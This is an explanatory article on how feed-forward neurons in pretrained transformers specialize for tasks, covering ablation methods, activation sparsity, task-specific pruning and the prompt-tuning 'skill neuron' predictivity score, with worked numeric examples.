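# Skill neurons and functional specialization in pretrained transformers

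## What a neuron in a transformer is and what it means for it to specialize

In a neural network, as in a brain, functional specialization means that some parts serve some tasks more than others. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Training adjusts all the numbers in an ordinary transformer together, toward a single objective, and nobody assigns parts of it to grammar, arithmetic or judging whether a film review is favorable. Even so, researchers have found small units inside these models, called neurons, whose activity correlates with one particular task, and they have spent years trying to establish how much the task depends on them.

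People want to locate skills in a model for both scientific and practical reasons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ask whether the brain's division into separate networks for language and for several kinds of reasoning is an accident of biology or something other intelligent systems also develop. A practical reason is compression, since a model with only one job could perhaps run without the parts that serve other jobs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, cut a model to 66.6% of its parameters by keeping only the neurons that ranked highest for a task, and it ran about 1.4 times as fast. A developer may also want to remove a skill, such as knowledge that helps with cyberattacks. Knowing where that knowledge is stored could help, because most of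 the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* seem to hide it rather than remove it.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part (many papers call it an MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe as "a shared communication channel". In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are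 Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Since every contribution stays in the sum, a change to one early part can reach any later part.

Pretraining sets the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, by having it predict tokens over a very large body of text. Older models such as BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks, while GPT and Llama models predict the next token. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for one purpose. Some variants use fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training only a few added ones.

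The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out at a time when most analysis concerned attention. They wrote the layer in a form that makes its units visible:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when $x$ points the same way as $k_i$. The layer applies the activation function $f$ to this number, multiplies the vector $v_i$ by the result, and adds that to its output. The formula omits the biases, which are constants that many models also add. A feed-forward neuron is one hidden unit, corresponding to one term of this sum, with input weights $k_i$ and output weights $v_i$.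 Its activation is $f(k_i \cdot x)$ at one token of one input. BERT's base version has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, or 36,864 in all, and the models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208.

Some papers use "neuron" to mean a single entry of the residual stream rather than a hidden unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* why the difference matters. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would give the same model, so no single entry is special. The activation function breaks that symmetry for hidden units because it acts on each one separately. This makes features of the input somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

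To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a layer has three neurons and uses vectors with two entries. Let $f$ be the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and let the input be $x$ = (2, 1).

| Neuron | k | v | k · x | Activation | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −1) | (3, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
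| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 3 | 3 | (−3, 6) |

The layer's output is the sum of the last column, (−1, 6). Switching off neuron 3 changes the output to (2, 0). Switching off neuron 2 changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. On the input (1, −2), however, the activations are 1, 2 and 0, the output is (7, 2), and switching off neuron 2 changes it to (1, 0). Whether a neuron matters therefore depends on which inputs the experimenter uses.

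ReLU is the simplest activation function. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It looks like ReLU with the corner rounded off, and an input of −1 gives about −0.16 instead of zero. Llama 3 and many other recent models use gated neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a neuron as the product of a "gate" and an "up" value. Each comes from its own dot product with $x$, and the gate also passes through a smooth function. A gated neuron therefore has two input weight vectors and one output weight vector. Its activation can be strongly negative, which subtracts a multiple of $v_i$ from the stream.

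### Ways to switch a neuron off

Ablation means disabling a unit by replacing its activation with some other value. The choice of value decides which question the experiment answers.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. It tests whether the task survives without anything the neuron contributes.
- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over some dataset. The neuron's constant contribution stays and only its variation from input to input disappears, so the test is whether the task needs that variation.
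- Noise ablation adds random numbers. Wang and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which tests how well the task tolerates an unreliable neuron. An activation much larger than the noise comes through almost intact.
- Resample and counterfactual ablation insert the value that the neuron takes on a different input, either a random one or a deliberate near-copy with a different answer ("the key" against "the keys", for a model that must continue with "is" or "are"). With a near-copy, the test is whether the neuron carries the information that separates the two.
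- Optimal ablation, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), searches for the constant that does the least harm, so that as little of the damage as possible comes from an odd replacement value.

In the example, neuron 1 has activation 2 on the input (2, 1) and activation 1 on the other input. On (2, 1), zero ablation removes two copies of the neuron's output vector. Mean ablation over these two inputs sets the activation to 1.5, which removes half a copy. Substituting the activation from the other input removes one copy.

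Zero is a convenient choice, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that it is arbitrary, and it can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a part unrelated to the task can still disrupt later parts that do contribute, because they all read the same stream. The damage then makes the zeroed part look as if it had a role in the task. But in the image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

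The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy drops from the two methods on grammatical tests. In five of the seven models, the two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or higher, which is unsurprising because the average activations in those models were close to zero. In GPT-2, where average activations were often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. Results from older, smaller models therefore need a closer look at the ablation method.

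### What "specialized" can mean

Papers on task neurons often move from one claim to a stronger one without a new experiment to support it, so it helps to distinguish four claims.

A neuron is selective for a task if its activity tracks the task, for instance if its activation is reliably higher on favorable reviews than on unfavorable ones. Establishing this takes only recordings. Necessity takes an intervention: the task has to suffer more when its neurons are ablated than when equally many random ones are. The random control is there because removing anything from a network costs some capacity. Li and Subramani express the difference as a share of the intact model's accuracy,

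$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after random ablation} - \text{accuracy after task ablation}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani take the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own units and subtract the average accuracy it loses when they ablate the units of other tasks. A result near zero means that ablating the task's own units harms it about as much as ablating those of other tasks. The removal of a skill is durable if further training, with the neurons still off, does not restore the skill.

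Suppose a model scores 90% on a sentiment task, where guessing would score 50%, and 80% on arithmetic. Suppose also that ablating 100 random neurons lowers each score by one point. The table gives made-up results for four groups of 100 neurons.

| Group | Sentiment labels predicted from the group's activations | Sentiment after ablation | Arithmetic after ablation | Sentiment after ablation and retraining |
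|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 89% | 79% | 90% |
| Q | 52% | 55% | 20% | 57% |
| R | 87% | 60% | 79% | 89% |
| S | 87% | 60% | 79% | 62% |

Group P is only selective, presumably because other neurons carry the same information. Group Q is necessary, with a score of (89 − 55)/90, or 0.38, but its activations reveal almost nothing about sentiment, and removing it also makes arithmetic performance collapse. Its neurons may keep the residual stream at a scale that later layers can handle. A search for arithmetic neurons would find the same group, so removing the "arithmetic neurons" would hurt sentiment as much as removing the "sentiment neurons", and the specificity gap would vanish. Group R appears to hold the skill, but if the model is retrained without it, other neurons take over. Only removing group S would permanently eliminate the model's ability to analyze sentiment.

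The table compares different tasks for the same neurons, whereas Li and Subramani compare different neurons on the same task. The two comparisons can disagree when one task is more easily disrupted than another, so a careful study reports both. Han and colleagues report both for 46 tasks in six models. When they ablated the neurons most important for one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same broad domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This shows specificity to a domain, such as language or social reasoning, which is coarser than specificity to a single task.

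Ablating one neuron at a time can make two neurons look unnecessary when they matter as a pair. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons in which suppressing either one makes no significant difference, while suppressing both does.

### From the sentiment neuron to skill neurons

The best-known early case of a specialized neuron comes from a recurrent network, which processes text in sequence and carries a memory forward, rather than from a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network to predict the next byte, roughly one character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at a positive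 or negative value also made the network write mostly favorable or unfavorable reviews.

The network also holds information about sentiment outside the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed that neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the same kind of film reviews fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on another dataset it rose slightly. Classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the one on the sentiment neuron alone. This resembles group P, except that Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the classifier and left the network intact, so their result does not settle whether the text the network generates depends on the neuron.

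Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) later intervened on neurons inside a transformer, BERT, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" with the answer left blank. They scored each feed-forward neuron by raising its activation in small steps from zero to its actual value and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept only the neurons that recurred across different wordings of a fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons picked for high activation alone lowered it by only 1.5%, which illustrates that strong activation is weak evidence that a neuron is necessary. Still, a 29% fall leaves most of the probability in place, and a single fact is much narrower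 than a skill.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues extended the study of neuron specialization from facts to whole tasks. They used the term "skill neurons" for neurons whose activations on a tuned prompt predict a task's labels with high accuracy.

Polysemantic neurons complicate all of this work. They respond to several unrelated things, so ablating one to target one task may harm another. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed it in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The resulting interference was tolerable because two features seldom appeared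 together. Researchers dispute how far this describes large models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that supplied much of the classic evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts added at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking program and the writer of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the word "John".

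## Why only a small share of neurons is active on any input

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features could share neurons because each feature was absent from most inputs. A similar sparsity appears in trained transformers, whose feed-forward neurons are inactive most of the time. This activation sparsity makes specialization look plausible. If only 3% of a layer's neurons respond to a given token, the neurons that respond to a film review may differ from those that respond to an arithmetic problem, although neurons can also be inactive for reasons unrelated to the task.

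### How sparse trained transformers are

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, by Li, You and colleagues (2023, first released in 2022), is the first systematic account of this effect, though earlier work on converting ordinary layers into experts had already noticed it. Li and colleagues studied T5, a language model that fills in missing stretches of text, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images. They used ReLU in both, so they could count a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. ViT normally uses GELU, and switching it to ReLU lowered its accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

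In the base version of T5, which has 3,072 neurons in each layer, 3.0% were active on an average token, or about 92 per layer. In ViT, 6.3% were active. Training produced this sparsity. Before training, about half the neurons are active because random weights give positive and negative dot products equally often. By the end of one T5 training run, the densest layer had 12.0% of its neurons active and the sparsest had 1.1%. These percentages were nearly the same on text held out from training.

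Which neurons are active depends on the input, as specialization requires. Li and colleagues tracked each neuron in T5's first layer over 409,600 tokens. A few were active about half the time, but 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and every neuron was active at least once. The 3% average therefore does not come from the same few neurons always being active while the rest never are.

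Larger models activated a smaller percentage of their neurons. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower versions fell below 1%. When Li and colleagues widened the layers instead of adding more, the percentage of active neurons fell but their number rose.

### Why training pushes activations down

Li and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about the last feed-forward layer at the moment training begins. Let $p_i$ be the value that neuron $i$ passes to the ReLU function $\sigma$, $v_i$ its output weights, $f$ the network's output and $y$ the target. If the error $\ell$ is half the squared distance between $f$ and $y$, then for an active neuron

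$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = v_i \cdot (f - y) = p_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(p_j)\, v_i \cdot v_j - v_i \cdot y$$

Before training, the output weights are random numbers that average zero and are unrelated to one another and to the target. The last two terms therefore average zero, while the first is positive. With an activation of 2 and a squared weight length of 0.5, for example, the average slope is 1. A positive slope means that, on average, the error grows with the neuron's activation, so training lowers the activation. The error grows because an untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output, which usually moves the output further from the target. Li and colleagues prove that the slope is also positive for cross-entropy, the error measure that language models use.

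ReLU makes the decline hard to reverse because its slope is zero for negative inputs. Once a neuron's input falls below zero on some token, that token no longer changes the neuron's weights.

The argument doesn't go far beyond the first training step. After one update, the output weights depend on the targets, so the last two terms may no longer average zero. The argument also implies that activation should fall, but not by how much. The average slope shrinks along with the activation, and the formula doesn't imply that 3% of neurons should stay active rather than 30%. For the rest of training, the evidence is the T5 measurements, in which the active share kept falling for a time and then leveled off.

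Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, try to cover deep networks over the whole of training. They start from the fact that an error changes a ReLU neuron's input weights only if the neuron is active. The squared gradient of a layer's input weights is then a sum with one term per active neuron, and dividing the sum by the average term gives the number of active neurons:

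$$\text{active neurons} = \frac{\text{average squared gradient of the input weights}}{\text{average of } \lVert x \rVert^2 \left(\partial \ell / \partial a_i\right)^2 \text{ over active neurons}}$$

$a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the formula treats each token as if it had its own copy of the weights. Peng and colleagues show that the numerator measures the curvature of the error around the current weights. Training on small random batches is known to favor flat regions, where this curvature is low.

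The formula holds for dense ReLU networks as well as sparse ones, so the explanation depends on how its numerator and denominator change. In the image transformers that Peng and colleagues trained, both rose during training, but the denominator rose faster. Measured by the numerator, the networks did not become flatter, so the link to flatness is less direct than the paper's framing suggests.

In a more telling experiment, they trained an image transformer with artificial activation functions that have a flat stretch at a nonzero output, and modified the network to strengthen the effect. In most layers at least 70% of activations were nonzero, yet in most of the deeper layers at least 70% of the slopes became zero. Training seems to favor neurons that don't react to small changes in their input, and with ReLU those are also the neurons that output zero.

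### Sparse networks with nothing to learn

Li and colleagues also asked whether sparsity reflects structure in the training data, and the answer is awkward for anyone who wants to read function into it. They trained ViT in three unnatural ways:

- On real images with entirely random labels, every layer ended with fewer than 10% of its neurons active.
- On images made of random pixels, the result was again below 10% in every layer.
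- On random pixels with random labels, never showing the same pair twice, the first four layers became sparser than in the ordinary model. The next four were denser, at roughly 10% to 20%.

The network in the third experiment has no pattern to find and no example to memorize, so it cannot acquire a skill, yet most of its neurons are still inactive on any given input. Different inputs would also activate different neurons in such a network, because their dot products with the input weights differ. So sparse activation does not show that neurons have functions, even when it varies with the input. The data do affect sparsity somewhat, since random labels made the early layers sparser and the later ones denser, but all three networks ended with far fewer active neurons than the initial 50%.

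Li and colleagues compare transformers with brains, but the comparison doesn't explain why so few of a transformer's neurons are active. Sparse firing may save a brain energy, whereas an ordinary transformer computes every neuron whether or not the result is zero. How separate modules could form when activity takes no extra energy is another question.

### Counting active neurons in current models

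Some recent models still produce activations that are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of zeros in two models that use the square of ReLU. In Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, 92.7% of activations were zero, and the share barely varied between batches of text. In a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

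In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a gated model with 1.5 billion parameters and ReLU in the gate. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer (16%) were active. When they added a small penalty on the size of activations to the training objective, the average fell below 30 neurons per layer, while mean accuracy on seven tests went from 46.4% to 46.2%. A model trained without such a penalty can therefore activate far more neurons than it needs.

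In the penalized model, the number of active neurons also depended on the kind of token. Fragments of web addresses and of contractions such as "doesn", which are usually followed by predictable text, activated the fewest neurons. Words like "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" and the first tokens of a text activated the most. Two tasks can therefore differ in overall activity because of their vocabulary or prompt length, regardless of the skills they require.

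Most current models have gates with smooth functions, and there exact zeros almost disappear. A common choice, SiLU, multiplies its input $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $z$ becomes more negative. An input of −1 gives about −0.27, and −5 gives about −0.03. The neuron multiplies this by its "up" value, which is also rarely zero. Many activations are tiny, but researchers need a rule for which ones to ignore. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compare three:

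- Top-k keeps a fixed number of neurons, those with the largest absolute activations.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group whose absolute activations make up a share $p$ of the layer's total.
- Max-p is a threshold. It keeps every neuron whose absolute activation is at least a fraction $p$ of the largest one.

Suppose six neurons have activations 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whose absolute values add up to 10. Top-k with $k$ = 3 keeps three neurons, top-p with $p$ = 0.8 keeps two, and max-p with $p$ = 0.1 keeps four. None of these rules uses the output weights, although a neuron with a small activation and large output weights can contribute more than one with a larger activation.

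Szatkowski and colleagues apply top-p in every layer, set the activations it leaves out to zero, and look for the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on nine tests. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons still needed falls from 50% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 26% in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3 models it falls from 56% at 1 billion to 48% at 8 billion. The trend is less regular in Qwen2.5, with 29% at 3 billion, 39% at 7 billion and 34% at 32 billion. The highest tolerable sparsity also varies considerably from one test to another, without a clear pattern.

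| Model | What counts as active | Share of feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Activation above zero | 3.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Activation above zero | 6.3% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | Activation above zero | 7.3% |
| Gated ReLU model, 1.5 billion, no penalty | Activation not zero | 16% |
| GPT-style model, 162 million | Activation above zero | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Needed to keep 99% of accuracy | 26% |
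| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Needed to keep 99% of accuracy | 48% |

The last two rows of the table measure tolerance to removal and the others measure inactivity, so the table doesn't show that Llama is sixteen times as active as T5. Developers can also fix the number of active neurons in advance. *Spark Transformer* (2025) builds top-k selection into a version of Gemma 2, so that 1,106 of 13,824 neurons, or 8%, are active in each layer on every token. The amount of activity is then the same for every task, and only which neurons are active can differ.

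### Whether different tasks activate different neurons

Sparse activation is evidence of specialization only if different tasks activate different neurons, and do so consistently on new examples of each task. Even then, this pattern would show that neurons respond selectively to a task without showing that the model needs them to perform it.

In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) looked for task-specific neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, using question answering, summarization and translation from German. They scored each neuron by summing its absolute activations over all tokens, and selected the top 40% in each layer. They did this for ten batches of ten prompts per task. Between batches of the same task, the selected neurons overlapped by 58.6% for question answering and by up to 69.5% for summarization. Between tasks the overlap was only about 24% to 26%, so they conclude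 that each task activates its own subset of neurons.

Sets this large overlap a good deal by chance. If two sets each hold a random 40% of a layer, they share 16% of the layer. That is 40% of either set. Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the shared neurons by all the neurons in at least one of the sets. For two random sets that each hold a fraction $q$ of the layer, it is

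$$J = \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

or 25% when $q$ is 0.4. The cross-task overlap of 24% to 26% is therefore exactly what chance would give if it is a Jaccard index, and well below chance if it is a share of one set. Kabakibo and colleagues do not define which they mean.

They also report a much higher overlap between tasks. For the top 40% of neurons on the same three tasks, the overlap is 68% to 72% between pairs of tasks and about 60% among all three. Using the Jaccard index doesn't explain the difference, because it only lowers the pairwise figures to 52% to 56%. The results could be consistent if the lower figure excludes neurons shared by all three tasks. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each task's set would contain 400, with about 280 shared by any two tasks and 240 shared by all three. Removing those 240 would leave each task with 160 neurons, about 40 of them shared with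 any one other task. That is 25%, in line with the lower figure.

Kabakibo and colleagues do not say that they removed the shared neurons, but if they did, the low overlap between tasks is largely a result of the removal. It would also be close to chance, since 160 neurons drawn at random from the remaining 760 would include about 21% of another task's set. The within-task figures would need the same removal to be comparable. With the shared neurons left in, different tasks overlap at least as much as different batches of the same task. But that comparison isn't fair, because the higher cross-task figures come from 100 prompts per task, while the within-task figures come from only ten per batch and are therefore noisier. The measurements are good evidence that a large core of neurons is active on all three tasks, but weak evidence that some neurons are specific to one task.

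Smaller sets overlap less by chance. *RACE* (2026) selects the top units separately for mathematics, code and general text, and computes a three-way Jaccard index. For feed-forward units, the index was 8.5% at the top 1% and 13.7% at the top 10%. Random selection would give about 0.003% and 0.4%, so the shared core appears here too, although most of the selected units are not common to all three domains. *CASS* (2026) ranks neurons in Qwen2.5 1.5B by their contribution, takes the top 20%, and finds that overlap between tasks is "generally low" in selected layers. For sets of that size, chance would give a Jaccard index of 11%.

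The overlap also depends on depth. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares the 500 most active neurons for each of several academic subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects overlap heavily. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects still share many neurons, but dissimilar ones share far fewer. By layer 35, the overlap has risen again. Averaging over all layers would hide much of this contrast.

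If every task uses the same core neurons, any two tasks will overlap more than chance, so random sets are a lenient baseline. For a stricter one, Han and colleagues keep each task's top 0.1% of neurons fixed, shuffle the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times, and check whether tasks from the same domain overlap more under the true labels than under the shuffled ones. A core common to all tasks cannot produce this difference.

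### Pruning a model for one task at a time

If tasks rely on different neurons, a model could skip some of them once the kind of task is known. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *SEAP* without retraining the model. They run examples of five kinds of task through it: code, mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge questions. One of their two scores for ranking neurons multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared length of its weight vector, so a neuron ranks low if its activation barely varies or it has little effect. For each kind of task, they zero the weights of the lowest-ranked neurons and attention heads, removing more from layers whose removal changes the output least. A small classifier then selects one of the five pruned versions for each prompt.

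On Llama 2 7B, pruning 20% lowered average accuracy over nine multiple-choice tests from 59.41% to 58.52%, and pruning half lowered it to 46.98%. Guessing would score roughly 33%, so pruning half removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Generation was 1.17 times as fast with 20% pruned and 1.48 times as fast with half pruned.

Performance fell much more on tasks in which the model has to write out an answer, so multiple-choice tests seem to understate what pruning removes. With 20% pruned, accuracy fell from 14.10% to 8.87% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 23.20% to 16.60% on the MBPP programming problems. The paper's text gives 68.3% as the share of performance retained on GSM8K, but that figure is for the average score across the two tests. On GSM8K alone, the share is 63%.

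FLAP, an older method, is a useful comparison for specialization because it uses the same score but prunes a model the same way for all tasks. When Liang and colleagues gave FLAP their division of pruning among layers, it reached 54.51% with 20% pruned and 38.88% with half pruned. Choosing neurons by task therefore seems to account for about 4 percentage points with 20% pruned and 8 with half pruned.

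Liang and colleagues also pruned the model using one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. Pruning with a dataset of the same kind as the test generally hurt performance less than pruning with a dataset of another kind, and several same-kind datasets worked as well as the test's own dataset or better. This suggests that some neurons matter for a broad category of tasks. Those neurons may also matter for other categories, since a neuron can rank high for all five kinds of task and survive in every pruned version.

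## Finding skill neurons with prompt tuning

The pruning method of Liang and colleagues ranks a neuron high for a kind of task when its activations vary a lot on that task. Those activations may vary with the length or subject of a film review, for example, and carry no information about whether the reviewer liked the film. Wang and colleagues set a stricter condition for skill neurons, requiring that the activation differ between inputs with different correct answers. Their search relies on a training method called prompt tuning.

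### Soft prompts

People usually steer a language model with a written prompt, which the model converts into vectors called embeddings. These vectors don't have to match real words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the embedded input and trained them by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. This method is called prompt tuning. For the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five tokens has only 20,480 numbers. At that size, prompt tuning matched ordinary fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, but it fell behind with smaller models. The trained vectors are mostly uninterpretable, although when Lester and colleagues initialized them with the embeddings of the label words, those words usually remained the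 nearest ones after training.

Wang and colleagues tuned soft prompts of 127 tokens for RoBERTa-base, which has the same layout as BERT-base and therefore 36,864 feed-forward neurons. The input consists of a blank, the soft prompt and the sentence. Training adjusts the prompt so that RoBERTa fills the blank with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative".

The soft prompt also gives researchers a fixed place to measure each neuron. A 20-token review yields 20 activations per neuron, which researchers have to combine somehow. Earlier methods took the average or the maximum over the sentence, but when Wang and colleagues tried both, they found hardly any neurons that predicted the labels well. A soft prompt occupies the same 127 positions in every input, so its activations are directly comparable, and attention can carry information from the whole sentence to those positions.

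How much information about the input reaches the soft prompt positions may depend on the variant of prompt tuning. *All You Need is One* (2025) found that soft prompts in T5-base attend mostly to one another and only slightly to the input, but it used a variant that inserts new prompt vectors at every layer and discards them after that layer. In ordinary prompt tuning, the same positions persist through all the layers and can accumulate information about the input.

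### The predictivity score

For a task with two labels, 0 and 1, the method has five steps.

1. Tune a soft prompt on the training set.
2. For each neuron and each prompt token, average the activation over the training set. This is the baseline activation.
3. On each validation sentence, take an activation above the baseline as a prediction of label 1 and any other activation as a prediction of label 0. Count how often this is right.
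4. If the accuracy is below 50%, replace it with its complement, so that 10% becomes 90%. A neuron that is reliably low for label 1 is as informative as one that is reliably high.
5. Keep the neuron's best prompt token. Repeat everything with four more prompts, tuned from different random starting points and data orders, and average the five results.

If $\mathrm{Acc}(N, p)$ is the accuracy of neuron $N$ at prompt token $p$, and $P_1$ to $P_5$ are the five prompts, the predictivity is

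$$\mathrm{Pred}(N) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}\ \max_{p \in P_r}\ \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(N,p),\ 1-\mathrm{Acc}(N,p)\big)$$

The skill neurons are the top neurons in this ranking. The method has no fixed cutoff, so the number used depends on the experiment.

Suppose there are eight validation reviews, one neuron and a prompt of two tokens, and the neuron's baselines from the training set are 0.4 at the first token and 1.1 at the second.

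| Review | Label | Activation at token 1 | Activation at token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Warm, quick and funny | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| I would happily see it again | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Not bad at all | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Two hours I want back | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Dull and far too long | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| The jokes fall flat | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| I wanted to like this | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

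At token 1, the neuron correctly classifies the first two reviews and all the negative ones except "Dull and far too long", so its accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%. At token 2, it correctly classifies only "Not bad at all", so its accuracy is 12.5% and the complement is 87.5%. The better token gives this run a score of 87.5%. If the other four runs give 75%, 87.5%, 100% and 75%, the neuron's predictivity is the average, 85%.

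Taking the complement and choosing the best token both inflate the score. With only eight reviews, a neuron whose predictions were random would average about 64% accuracy at a single token after taking the complement. The inflation shrinks as the validation set grows. Wang and colleagues used 13,470 validation sentences for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. By a rough calculation, choosing the best of 127 tokens would raise a random neuron's accuracy on that set to only about 51%.

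They split tasks with three labels into two-way questions. For MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the first question separates implication from contradiction and the second separates "neither" from the other two labels. The prompts are still those of the full task. A list of 100 skill neurons then contains the top 50 for each question. The score doesn't correct for the imbalance in the second question, where two thirds of the inputs have the same answer if the three labels are equally common. In that case, a neuron that stays below its baseline on almost every input, because a few large activations raise the average, would score about 67% even if its activation were unrelated to the label.

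Two of these choices came from preliminary experiments, in which averaging over prompt tokens instead of taking the best one, or counting only neurons with high activations for label 1, gave much lower scores. Wang and colleagues also considered ranking neurons by the damage from disabling each one, but testing every neuron separately would have taken too much computation. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) later ranked skill neurons by gradients instead of activations.

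### How much one neuron can predict

The table compares the prompt-tuned model with its best skill neuron. For Tweet and MNLI, which have three labels, the skill-neuron figure comes from a small classifier that takes two activations, one from the top neuron for each two-way question.

| Task | What the labels separate | Prompt-tuned model | Top skill neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Favorable and unfavorable review sentences | 91.8% | 91.6% |
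| IMDB | Favorable and unfavorable full reviews | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Tweet | Positive, negative and neutral tweets | 70.0% | 56.0% |
| MNLI | Implication, contradiction, neither | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| AG News | Business and sports news | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| DBpedia | Companies and athletes | 99.7% | 99.8% |

On five of the seven tasks, a single neuron out of the model's 36,864 does as well as the whole model. The two topic tasks are easy because Wang and colleagues kept only two of the four topics in AG News and two of the 14 in DBpedia. The QNLI result is more impressive because the answer depends on how two pieces of text relate.

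These figures don't imply that a single neuron performs the task. Earlier layers may already have computed the answer before the signal reaches a neuron in a late layer, and many neurons may carry a copy of it. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, found that highly predictive neurons do tend to be in the upper layers.

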